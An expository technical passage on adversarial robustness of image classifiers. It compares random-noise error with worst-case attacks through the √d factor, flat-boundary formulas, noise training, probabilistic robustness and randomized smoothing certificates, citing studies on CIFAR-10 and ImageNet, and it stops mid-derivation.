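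Logistic regression also has an exact worst case, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derive for the ℓ∞ limit. Let z be the logit, with its sign chosen so that a positive z means a correct answer. The clean loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), and the adversary lowers z by ε‖w‖₁. (The printed formula has the penalty's sign wrong for one of the two classes.)

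Suppose an image has 784 pixels, all the weights have the same size, ‖w‖₁ is 40 and z is 5. With ε = 0.25, the limit that Goodfellow and colleagues use for handwritten digits, the adversary lowers z from 5 to −5 and raises the loss from 0.0067 to 5.0. Moving each pixel up or down by 0.25 at random typically changes z by only 0.36 and raises the average loss to only 0.0072.

The first-order formula also badly underestimates the loss the adversary adds in this example, predicting an increase of 0.07. The loss is nearly flat where the classifier is confident, but the attack moves the input out of that region. A small loss gradient at the training points therefore doesn't by itself protect against the attack.

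### A factor of √d

The two perturbations in this example have the same size in every pixel and differ only in their signs. With random signs, the pixels' contributions mostly cancel when the model adds them up, whereas the adversary chooses signs that make all the contributions push the same way.

A random vector in d dimensions typically has a component along any fixed direction of only about 1/√d of its length. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate has a length of about σ√d, but it moves a linear output with weight vector w by only about σ‖w‖. A step of the same length along w moves the output by σ√d‖w‖, which is √d times as far. That factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates, and about 388 for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet.

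*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by randomly sampling around an input. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced its accuracy to zero.

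Goodfellow and colleagues traced the problem to the near-linear behaviour of networks. If a linear function has d inputs and its weights have an average size of m, an ℓ∞ adversary can change the output by εmd, which grows with d even though no input changes by more than ε. They also explained that noise is an inefficient defence because its expected dot product with any fixed vector is zero. In many cases, noise therefore hardly makes the input more difficult, and it may even lower the loss. Two networks they trained with noise of at most ε per input misclassified 86% and 90% of attacked digits, compared with 89% without noise.

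The adversarial loss is an upper bound on the average loss under any noise that stays within the same limit as the adversarial perturbations, because a maximum is never below an average. A network with a low adversarial loss must therefore do well under such noise. But a low average loss guarantees almost nothing about the adversarial loss, since a high loss on a tiny share of the perturbations barely changes the average.

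The √d factor also holds for nonlinear classifiers if their decision boundaries are flat enough. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that the distance to the boundary in a random direction is larger than the shortest distance by a factor of order √d. They also showed that the factor falls to about √(d/m) if an adversary can choose any perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace. If m is 1% of d, the adversary can find an error at about 10 times the shortest distance.

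The theorem's flatness condition is strict. For a random direction, the largest ball that touches the boundary without crossing it must have a radius more than 5d times the distance from the input to the boundary. For CIFAR-10, that is over 15,000 times the distance. Fawzi and colleagues still report that the theorem's estimates closely match measurements on deep networks.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how rarely random noise finds a nearby error. If a flat boundary lies at distance a from the input, a random point in a ball of radius b around the input falls on the other side with probability at most

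½ (1 − a²/b²)^(d/2).

For d = 3,072, this is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ when the ball is five times as wide as the distance to the boundary, and about 10⁻⁷ when it is ten times as wide as that distance.

Real networks are less extreme. Sutton and colleagues trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and drew 2,000 random perturbations for each test image whose classification an attack could change. At least one draw changed the answer for 2.6% of these images when the perturbations were up to five times as long as the attack, and for 41% when they were up to ten times as long. Even for the longer perturbations, the flat-boundary formula would give at most 0.02%. Either the boundaries bend towards the images, or the attack often missed a shorter perturbation that would have worked. Still, random perturbations several times longer than a successful attack mostly left the answer unchanged.

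### Curvature averages out too

The second-order term of the expansion has the same problem. At any point, the Hessian has d perpendicular principal directions, each with its own curvature, and the Laplacian is the sum of these curvatures. Noise of length s = σ√d therefore adds s²/2 times the *average* curvature to the expected loss, while, where the gradient is zero, the worst perturbation of the same length adds s²/2 times the *largest* curvature.

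If the loss curves equally in every direction, an adversary adds as much to it as noise does on average. If it curves in only one of 3,072 directions, the adversary adds 3,072 times as much. Squared error at a perfectly fitted point is an example of the second case, because it curves only along the network's gradient. The ratio there is the square of the corresponding factor for the output, which is about 55.

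Curvatures of opposite sign can also cancel in the average. If the loss has curvature 2 in one direction, −2 in another and none elsewhere, the Laplacian is zero and noise adds nothing to the average loss at second order. An adversary can still add ε² to the loss by moving a distance ε along the first direction.

### Can stronger noise make up the difference?

One response is to raise σ until the noise penalty is as large as the adversarial one. For a linear model with zero residual, the penalties are σ²‖w‖² and ε²‖w‖², so they match at σ = ε, with no factor of √d. The remedy therefore seems to require little noise.

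But ε limits the length of the whole perturbation, while noise with σ = ε has a length of about ε√d. To match an ℓ2 adversary with ε = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the noise must have a standard deviation of 0.5 in every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives it a total length of about 28.

An ℓ∞ adversary is even harder to match. The condition becomes σ‖w‖ = ε‖w‖₁, which simplifies to σ = ε√d when all the weights have equal magnitude. At ε = 8/255, σ would have to be 1.74, which is more than the range of the colour values.

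A linear model can in principle learn from such inputs, given enough of them, because the noise still amounts to a ridge penalty. A nonlinear network has more difficulty, because the noisy copies of images from different classes overlap, which makes the best answer a blend of their targets, and because the small-noise expansion can hardly hold for a noise vector of length 28. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Sutton and colleagues found that training with large random perturbations sharply lowered accuracy without significantly reducing the networks' susceptibility to attack.

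If the residual is not zero, no single σ works for all examples. Setting the two linear penalties equal gives

σ² = ε² + 2ε|r|/‖w‖,

so the required noise depends on the error for each example. In the case with w = (3, 4), r = 1 and ε = 0.1, it is σ = 0.22 instead of 0.1.

Equal penalties do not guarantee equal solutions either, so adversarial training is not just noise training with a heavier penalty. Suppose that the only inputs are 1 and −1, the target equals the input and the model is f(x) = wx. Noise with σ = 0.1 shrinks the best weight from 1 to 0.990. The adversarial loss is (|1 − w| + ε|w|)², which is smallest at exactly w = 1 for any ε below 1. With ε = 0.1, both penalties are 0.01 at w = 1, but shrinking the weight leaves a residual that the attack enlarges, and this raises the adversarial loss more than the smaller weight reduces it.

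An explicit gradient penalty avoids part of the difficulty because it can be made as strong as one likes without adding noise to the images. An attack can still exploit the function's behavior a short distance from the training inputs. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, networks trained with such a penalty were about half as accurate under attack as adversarially trained ones.

### Objectives between the average and the worst case

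The average ignores rare failures, and the maximum depends on nothing but the single worst one. Rice and colleagues connect the two with a family of objectives indexed by a number q:

( average over δ of L(f(x + δ), t)^q )^(1/q).

The objective (E[loss^q])^(1/q), with the expectation taken over perturbations, equals the average loss at q = 1 and approaches the maximum as q grows. If the loss is 10 on one perturbation in a million and zero on the rest, the objective is 0.00001 at q = 1, 2.5 at q = 10 and 8.7 at q = 100.

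The objective is hard to compute when q is large, because nearly all of the average comes from perturbations that random sampling will probably never draw. Rice and colleagues instead use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that follows the gradient of the loss. The samples start as ordinary random perturbations and drift towards higher loss. On CIFAR-10, for a network trained on random noise, this method estimated the objective at q = 1,000 as 3.14, while 500 random draws gave 0.76. The higher estimate is more accurate, because random draws tend to miss the high losses.

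The table shows their estimates for three networks on CIFAR-10, with perturbations spread uniformly within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03. The last column is the loss under a PGD attack.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Uniform noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

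The noise-trained network has the lowest average loss, and already at q = 100 it has twice the loss of the adversarially trained one.

Even at q = 1,000, the objective remains far from the loss under attack, and dimension again offers an explanation. A box with half the side length of the allowed one fills only 2⁻³⁰⁷² of its volume. If the loss were 10 inside the smaller box and zero outside, the objective at q = 1,000 would be 1.2. For the objective to come close to the loss in such a small region, q has to be comparable with the number of input coordinates.

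Training on these objectives is possible but takes a lot of computation. On handwritten digits, training at q = 1,000 gave a loss of 1.65 under attack, compared with 7.36 for noise training and 0.27 for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the number of samples needed at each step made training much harder.

### Tolerating a small share of errors

The number q has no direct meaning for a user. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a tolerance ρ instead. An input counts as a failure if the network errs on more than a fraction ρ of the perturbations around it, and training minimizes the number of failures. With ρ = 0.01, the network is correct on at least 99% of the perturbations around every input that passes. The errors on the other perturbations, up to 1%, can lie anywhere around the input, and an adversary needs to find only one of them.

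Because the count of failures jumps from 0 to 1, the method trains on a smoother substitute, the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of the perturbations. In finance, this quantity is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). The algorithm estimates it from random draws, without searching for the worst case.

Robey and colleagues analyze a linear classifier on two Gaussian classes, with perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball of radius ε. They prove that requiring robustness to every perturbation lowers accuracy by an amount that does not shrink as the dimension d grows. If the classifier is allowed to fail on any fixed fraction ρ > 0 of perturbations, the loss in accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so in high dimensions robustness to nearly all perturbations barely reduces accuracy.

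The same proposition shows that the trade-off disappears because the robustness requirement becomes very weak. The best classifier at tolerance ρ is also the best against a true adversary with a smaller radius, equal to the distance from the centre of the ball to a hyperplane that cuts off a fraction ρ of its volume. In 3,072 dimensions with ρ = 0.01, that radius is only about 0.04ε. Protection against an adversary with half the original radius would require ρ to be below 10⁻¹⁹².

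Robey and colleagues also prove that for some classes of models, probabilistic robustness needs no more training examples than ordinary learning, while worst-case robustness needs many more. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) show in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* that this doesn't hold in general. For every ρ, they construct a class of classifiers with a very low VC dimension, the usual measure of a class's complexity. Even so, no amount of data guarantees that a learner choosing from this class will find a classifier that is close to the best in it.

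The construction relies on the sharp threshold. Around certain inputs, every classifier in the class errs on exactly a share ρ of the perturbations, and a tiny extra region of errors determines whether the input counts as a failure. If the loss instead changes at a bounded rate with the share of errors, minimizing the average loss on the training data works for every class with a finite VC dimension.

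In Robey and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the perturbations were uniform within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and the attack was PGD.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Images that withstand 99% of perturbations | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Uniform noise | 94.21% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

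The new method achieved its objective, classifying 88.55% of the images correctly under at least 99% of the perturbations, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. But an attack within the same limit still made it misclassify nearly every image.

The CVaR method's advantage over plain noise did not reappear when Zhang and colleagues tested it with ResNet-18. They report that 98.0% of images withstand 99% of the perturbations after adversarial training, 94.9% after uniform noise training and 92.6% after CVaR training. They conclude that adversarial training gives robustness to random noise as a by-product. These percentages count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. Zhang and colleagues corrected the original code to do this, arguing that a network that is consistently wrong about an image is not usefully robust.

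Excluding those images also leaves out adversarial training's lower clean accuracy. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives an approximate accuracy under noise on all test images of 82.2% for adversarial training, 89.4% for uniform noise and 83.2% for CVaR. The first figure agrees with the 82.3% that Robey and colleagues measured. Plain noise training therefore does best when the noise is about as strong as in training. With noise four times as large, adversarial training does better by either measure, with about 80% of all answers correct against 66%.

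The CVaR network also classified 42% of the images correctly under a ten-step PGD attack but none under a stronger attack, so it appeared resistant only because the first attack was weak.

More recent methods adjust adversarial training towards the average case. One, AT-PR, runs several attacks on each image and trains on the adversarial example that has the largest region of errors around it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, its accuracy was 2.5 points higher than ordinary adversarial training's on clean images and 2.3 points lower under AutoAttack. Each pass through the data took five times as long. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) gives less weight to extreme outliers among the adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its models withstood random perturbations, especially large ones, better than models trained with AT-PR or five forms of adversarial training, but lost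 a little accuracy under attack.

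## What does a network's error rate in noise say about its nearest error?

Random perturbations rarely hit the errors that an attack finds, but how often they hit one still indicates how far away the nearest error is. For a flat decision boundary, the error rate in noise determines this distance exactly, and trained networks roughly follow the same formula. The distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls, so training on noise can make a network much more accurate in noise while hardly moving its nearest errors.

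### The formula for a flat boundary

Take an image x that the network classifies correctly, and let μ be the share of its noisy copies that the network gets wrong. Suppose that the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance a from x. A noisy copy lands on the wrong side if the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary exceeds a. For Gaussian noise, that part has standard deviation σ whatever the number of input coordinates. The error rate is therefore μ = Φ(−a/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Solving for the distance gives

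a = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the formula with an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, 24 times as far. In three dimensions, a typical noisy point would be only 0.17 away, closer than the error. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula and matters only because noise vectors are longer in higher dimensions.

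The normal distribution has thin tails, so even a large drop in the error rate moves the nearest error only slightly farther away. At σ = 0.1, lowering the error rate from 1% to 0.1% moves a flat boundary from 0.23 to 0.31, and lowering it to one in a million moves the boundary only to 0.48. To put the nearest error beyond 0.5, a common ℓ2 limit for attacks on CIFAR-10, the network would have to misclassify fewer than 3 in 10 million noisy copies.

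### Errors of any shape

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends part of this result to boundaries that are not flat. Among all regions that contain a given share of the noisy copies, it identifies the one with the fewest noisy copies close to it. The answer is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. For errors of any shape with rate μ, the probability that a noisy copy lies within distance r of an error is therefore at least

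Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ).

This probability reaches one half at r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. So if μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), with equality when the errors fill a half-space. For any network with an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error.

The inequality does not limit the distance from the clean image to an error. Suppose that a CIFAR-10 classifier misclassifies every input more than 5.71 from the clean image x and no input closer than that. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.54, give or take 0.07, so about 1% of the noisy copies are misclassified. A typical noisy copy is only about 0.17 from the nearest error, but the clean image is 5.71 from one.

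The clean image can also be much closer to an error than the formula predicts, because a tiny pocket of errors at distance 0.01 would add practically nothing to the error rate. The formula's accuracy for clean images therefore depends on the shape of the boundary and can only be determined by measurement.

### Measurements on trained networks

Ford and colleagues measured both quantities for five networks. On CIFAR-10 they used an ordinary network, a network trained with Gaussian noise, and a publicly available adversarially trained network. On ImageNet they used an ordinary Inception v3 network and a noise-trained one, because no suitable adversarially trained network was available. When training with noise, they drew a new noise strength for each image, between zero and a maximum of σ = 0.4 in these comparisons.

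For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with PGD, up to an ℓ2 distance of 1. Most results lay close to the flat-boundary prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were further away than predicted. Noise training and adversarial training both increased the tolerated noise and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training had more effect on the tolerated noise and adversarial training had more effect on the distance.

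In a second test, they drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy, and compared the median distance to an error with the isoperimetric limit. All five networks were close to the limit, so errors can be much farther from these noisy images only if a network makes fewer of them in noise. This is the strongest evidence for treating the two kinds of error as one phenomenon, although it doesn't directly concern clean images.

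PGD may miss the nearest error, so the measured distances are upper limits. They can also depend heavily on the choice of attack. In one ImageNet example, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle when the noise had σ = 0.08. The formula puts the nearest such error at 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack not limited to one class found an error at 0.024, where the network gave the label indri, a kind of lemur. If the boundary at that distance were flat, the network would label 38% of the noisy copies as indri. Either the network often made that mistake in noise, or its boundary there was far from flat.

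### Curved boundaries and many classes

The √d relation of Fawzi and colleagues depends on the same flatness. They tested its version for attacks within a random subspace, using 1,000 images for each of four combinations of network and dataset. The shortest successful perturbations averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length.

The smallest subspaces still contained 1% of the dimensions, about 1,500 for an ImageNet image, so an attacker had many directions to choose from. These measurements are therefore weaker evidence about purely random noise. The theorem's limits are also very loose for a single random direction. With two classes and a flat boundary, one version guarantees only that, with a probability of at least 70%, the distance to the boundary along that direction is between 0.3√d and 33√d times the shortest distance. The range is wide because a random direction can run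 almost parallel to the boundary.

Fawzi and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of several networks. The boundaries were nearly straight, except where the regions of different classes met. Even if each boundary is flat, the flat-boundary formula can be wrong when there are several wrong classes, because their error rates add up. Suppose nine wrong classes each have a flat boundary at the same distance from the image, in perpendicular directions. If their combined error rate at σ = 0.1 is 1%, each boundary is 0.31 away, whereas the formula for a single boundary gives 0.23.

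### Noise training on corrupted images

If errors in noise and adversarial examples have a common cause, training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues confirmed this for small attacks. In tests with 100 steps of PGD, noise training moderately improved adversarial robustness, and adversarial training improved it more.

They also tested the networks on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, at five levels of severity. When they applied the corruptions in memory, noise training raised overall accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6%. Accuracy on images with Gaussian noise rose from 40.3% to 67.5%, but accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.0% on images with fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on images with low contrast.

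The overall figures average 11 corruptions. Ford and colleagues left out Gaussian noise because the network had trained on it, and three others because of software problems. Two of the 11 are also kinds of noise. Without them, the average rises only from 46.4% to 49.4%, so more than half of the overall gain comes from noise that resembles the training noise.

The gain also depends on how the images are stored. The public version of ImageNet-C uses compressed JPEG files, and overall accuracy on these rose only from 38.8% to 42.7%. Under the most severe Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network correctly classified 57% of the images when they were kept in memory and 10% after they were compressed, although the two versions look almost the same.

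A similar benchmark for CIFAR-10, whose images are not compressed, allows a comparison with adversarial training. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severity levels.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarial | Noise up to σ = 0.1 | Noise up to σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% | 74.7% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% | 84.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% | 82.9% |
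| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% | 51.8% |
| Low contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% | 41.5% |

Noise training and adversarial training have similar average accuracy, and both do much worse than ordinary training on fog and low contrast. The gradient penalty may explain this. A network whose output changes slowly with its input needs larger differences between inputs to tell them apart, and fog and low contrast shrink those differences. Training with stronger noise reduced accuracy on these two corruptions further and brought the overall average below that of the ordinary network.

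Networks trained with noise still make errors in noise. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.15, a network reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. At σ = 0.25, the accuracies were 99.4% and 62.2%. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand under noise. If the boundaries are flat, each of those images has an error within a distance of 0.31.

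### An exception and a test for defences

An adversarially trained MNIST network does not fit the pattern. It resists small ℓ∞ perturbations, yet in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 it classifies only 78.2% of the digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It also does worse under two of three other random distortions. Ford and colleagues attribute this to thresholding, in which the network in effect rounds each pixel to black or white and so ignores changes that don't cross the threshold. Strong Gaussian noise pushes many pixels across the threshold, and the decision boundary is far from flat.

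Noise can also expose defences that only appear to work. Several earlier defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing of the input, had seemed to resist attacks only because they deprived the attacks of useful gradients. None of the ones Ford and colleagues tested improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. They recommend testing defences in noise because it is much easier than measuring adversarial robustness. But the digit network would fail this test even though it is robust to small ℓ∞ changes, so a poor result in noise suggests that a defence has failed but doesn't prove it.

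### Accurate, stable in noise and easy to attack

Sutton and colleagues emphasize the other side of the same geometry. They prove that a classifier can be accurate, stable under random perturbations and vulnerable to small attacks on nearly every input, all at once. In their simplest model, the inputs of each class lie in a ball of radius 1, and a flat boundary runs midway between the two balls at distance a from each centre. If the inputs are uniformly distributed, the theorems give three limits:

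- The share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong is at most ½(1 − a²)^(d/2).
- The share that no perturbation of length b can push across the boundary is at most ½(1 − (b − a)²)^(d/2), for b between a and 1 + a.
- The probability that a random perturbation of length up to b leads to an error is at most (1 − a²/(1 + b)²)^(d/2), for b greater than a.

For d = 3,072 and a = 0.1, the classifier errs on at most about one input in 10 million. An attack of length 0.2 succeeds on all but about the same share of inputs. A random perturbation of length up to 0.2 causes an error at most about twice in 100,000 tries, and one of length up to 1 causes an error at most 2% of the time.

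The balls overlap heavily, but in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to the plane through its centre. Most inputs are therefore about 0.1 from the boundary, on the correct side. If a distribution is at most A times as dense as the uniform one, for some constant A, the limits grow by a factor of A. More general theorems allow uneven boundaries and other distributions.

In the flat model, the gradient of the loss points straight at the boundary, so the attack is easy to compute. A perturbation that pushes one input clearly across the boundary also changes the classifier's prediction for most other inputs of the same class.

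The gap between random noise and attacks disappears if the classes have no margin between them. Sutton and colleagues model this case with two half-balls that touch along their flat faces. Most inputs then lie very close to the boundary, at a distance that shrinks as d grows, and the error rate under random perturbations of a fixed length does not fall to zero. Random tests therefore miss the vulnerability because of a small but definite margin between the classes.

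This is consistent with the flat-boundary formula. Ford and colleagues hold σ fixed, so the noise vector gets longer as d increases, while Sutton and colleagues hold the perturbation's length fixed, so the noise in each coordinate gets weaker. By the formula, noise must be about 24 times as long as the distance to a flat boundary to cause a 1% error rate in 3,072 dimensions, and about 167 times as long for 224-by-224 ImageNet photographs. Sutton and colleagues tried perturbations only up to ten times as long as the attack. On ImageNet, at least one of 2,000 such perturbations changed the answer for only 2.5% of the images with one standard network and 1.4% with another.

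The formula can be applied to two of their CIFAR-10 images. For a cat, an attack found an error at distance 1.94, and 4.15% of random perturbations of length 19.4 also caused errors. A flat boundary with that error rate would be 0.61 away. For an aeroplane, the attack found an error at distance 0.39, and 0.2% of random perturbations of length 3.92 caused errors, which would put a flat boundary 0.20 away. In both cases, the formula suggests that a better attack might have found a much closer error.

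### Does noise training help against attacks?

The two papers do differ on the value of noise training. Sutton and colleagues trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, adding uniform noise of three strengths to the inputs. The table shows their test results, averaged over nine pairs of classes. The attack lengths are ℓ2 distances and include only successful attacks.

| Largest noise per colour value | Equivalent σ | Clean accuracy | Images open to attack | Mean attack length |
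|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93% | 90% | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 92% | 94% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 89% | 93% | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 0.58 | 84% | 90% | 1.01 |

Even training with the strongest noise left as many images open to attack as ordinary training did, and it lowered accuracy by 9 points. Sutton and colleagues caution that the longer attacks at high noise levels may be an artefact. The less accurate networks misclassify many images near the boundary, and those images are left out when attack length is measured.

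The noise levels overlap with those of Ford and colleagues, so noise level can't explain the disagreement. The measures of success differ more. Sutton and colleagues count an image as vulnerable if any perturbation up to length 5 along a single gradient direction changes the network's answer. If a network's nearest errors moved from 0.2 to 0.4, it would be more robust to small attacks, but this count would not change. PGD tests at small distances can detect such a gain.

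The attack lengths are also hard to compare between networks, because the attack computes the gradient once and then moves in a straight line. On a strongly curved function, that line may miss much closer errors. Noise training may make the function smoother, so that the gradient points more directly toward the nearest error. This could explain why attacks became shorter, from 0.91 to 0.51, with the weakest noise. The noise may instead have brought errors closer, and only a stronger attack could distinguish the two explanations.

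The experiments of Sutton and colleagues therefore do not rule out the moderate gain that Ford and colleagues found, but they do show that noise training leaves most images vulnerable to larger attacks. The flat-boundary formula makes both results plausible. If noise training lowers an image's error rate at σ = 0.1 from 10% to 0.1%, the distance to its nearest error grows from 0.13 to 0.31. An attack limited to a distance of 0.2 would then no longer succeed, but one limited to 0.5 still would.

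### Recent tests with stronger attacks

The largest recent comparison is a benchmark of 229 networks by Zhang and colleagues. Its noise-trained networks, which included some trained with uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise, had near-zero accuracy under attack. For the weak uniform noise on CIFAR-10, even an error rate of one in a million would, by the formula, put a flat boundary only 0.09 from the image, while the attack could move the image by 1.74. The result is strong evidence against weak noise as a defence, but it does not rule out a moderate gain from stronger noise against smaller attacks.

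Other recent experiments have shown larger gains but also add noise when the network is in use. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise and kept the noise on during testing. Accuracy rose from 1.3% to 49.6% under an ℓ2 attack with a limit of 0.51 and from 0.2% to 25.5% under an ℓ∞ attack with a limit of 0.03, but fell from 74.5% to 68.5% on clean images.

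Part of this gain comes from noise making the attacker's gradients less reliable, since each gradient depends on one draw of noise while the network's answer depends on another. Expectation over transformation (EoT) makes attacks more reliable by averaging the gradient over many draws. Under an EoT attack, accuracy was only 12.0%, still well above the ordinary network's 0.2%.

Fresh noise can also undo an attack that only just succeeds. If the attacked image lies barely beyond a flat boundary, the noise returns it to the correct side about half the time. Stalder and colleagues argue that noise works well against errors that form thin filaments, because a random push easily moves the image out of them, and poorly against errors that form a large ball. An attacker who knows about the noise can move the image further past the boundary, if the limit on the attack's size allows it.

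The shape of the noise also matters. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, added two kinds of Gaussian noise to a hidden layer of a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. One was equally strong in all directions. The other had the same total variance but was strongest in the directions in which attacks had moved the layer's activations. Under a PGD-type attack of strength 0.10, accuracy was 26% with the evenly spread noise and 54% with the shaped noise. Evenly spread noise has little of its variance in the few directions an attack uses, and shaping the noise puts more there.

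## How does randomized smoothing turn random noise into a worst-case guarantee?

To make a prediction, randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer, whereas a network trained with noise usually classifies the clean input once. Each answer's share of the votes changes only gradually as the input moves, whatever network classifies the copies. One can therefore prove that no perturbation within a certain distance changes the most common answer.

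### A vote over noisy copies

The method starts from any classifier f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise ξ with standard deviation σ in each coordinate and returns

g(x) = the class that f(x + ξ) is most likely to equal.

Suppose f has a small pocket of errors next to an image x. An attacker who finds the pocket can change f's answer with a tiny perturbation. But the vote over noisy copies of the image hardly changes, because almost none of the copies land in the pocket. To change the vote, the attacker has to shift the whole cloud of copies to where f most often gives a different answer.

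### Averaging the loss and averaging the classifier

Noise training also takes an average over noise, but of the loss. If F(x) is the probability that the network gives to the right class, training with cross-entropy minimizes

average of −ln F(x + ξ).

Smoothing averages the classifier's output instead. In the version that averages probabilities rather than votes, the loss of the smoothed classifier is

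−ln [ average of F(x + ξ) ].

The average loss over the noisy copies can be much larger than the loss of the averaged classifier, because a few confident mistakes can dominate the former while barely affecting the latter. If F is 0.999 on 90% of the noisy copies and one in a million on the rest, the average loss is 1.38 and the loss of the averaged classifier is 0.11.

The distinction also matters when attacking a smoothed classifier. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, point out that such an attack should maximize the second expression. Maximizing the first instead finds a perturbation that fools the base classifier even under noise, and earlier attacks of that kind had not worked well.

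A network trained with noise normally makes each prediction from a single input, and a low average loss over noisy inputs does not guarantee that prediction. Randomized smoothing instead classifies by averaging the network's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, note that their guarantee depends only on the noise at prediction time. They train with one draw of noise per example and average over many draws only at prediction time.

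In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) likewise call noise during testing the key component of their method. They also train the network to give similar outputs on clean and noisy images, but do not claim that this training alone makes it robust to attacks. The model was vulnerable when they set the test noise to zero.

### The certified radius

Suppose that f gives class A to at least a share pA of the noisy copies of x, and every other class to at most a share pB, with pA at least as large as pB. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g then returns A for every input within an ℓ2 distance of less than

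R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. This distance is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R is 1.16.

The theorem holds for any f, including a network of any size and design, or even a random function. As in the flat-boundary formula, the number of input coordinates does not appear in the bound. For images, smoothing therefore uses large random perturbations to protect against much smaller worst-case ones.

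The radius grows with σ only if the vote stays equally clear. Suppose f has a flat boundary at distance 1 from x. At σ = 0.5, 97.7% of the noisy copies stay on the correct side, but at σ = 1 only 84.1% do. The formula gives a radius of 1 in both cases because the weaker vote exactly cancels the increase in σ.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one centred on x and the other on x + δ, where δ is the attacker's perturbation. It assumes only that f returns A on at least a share pA of the first cloud, and finds the smallest share of the second cloud on which f could return A.

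An imaginary opponent may design f, subject to one constraint: the region where f does not return A can hold at most a share 1 − pA of the first cloud. The opponent wants that region to hold as much of the second cloud as possible. At a point z, the second cloud is denser than the first by a factor of

exp( [δ·(z − x) − ½‖δ‖²] / σ² ).

This factor depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The opponent should therefore place errors at the points furthest along δ first, then move inwards until the errors cover a share 1 − pA of the first cloud. The errors then fill a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. This argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two distributions apart.

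The rest takes only the one-dimensional normal distribution. Along δ, the noise has standard deviation σ, so the half-space starts at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. Moving the centre of the cloud by ‖δ‖ towards it shortens that distance by ‖δ‖. At x + δ, A's share is therefore at least

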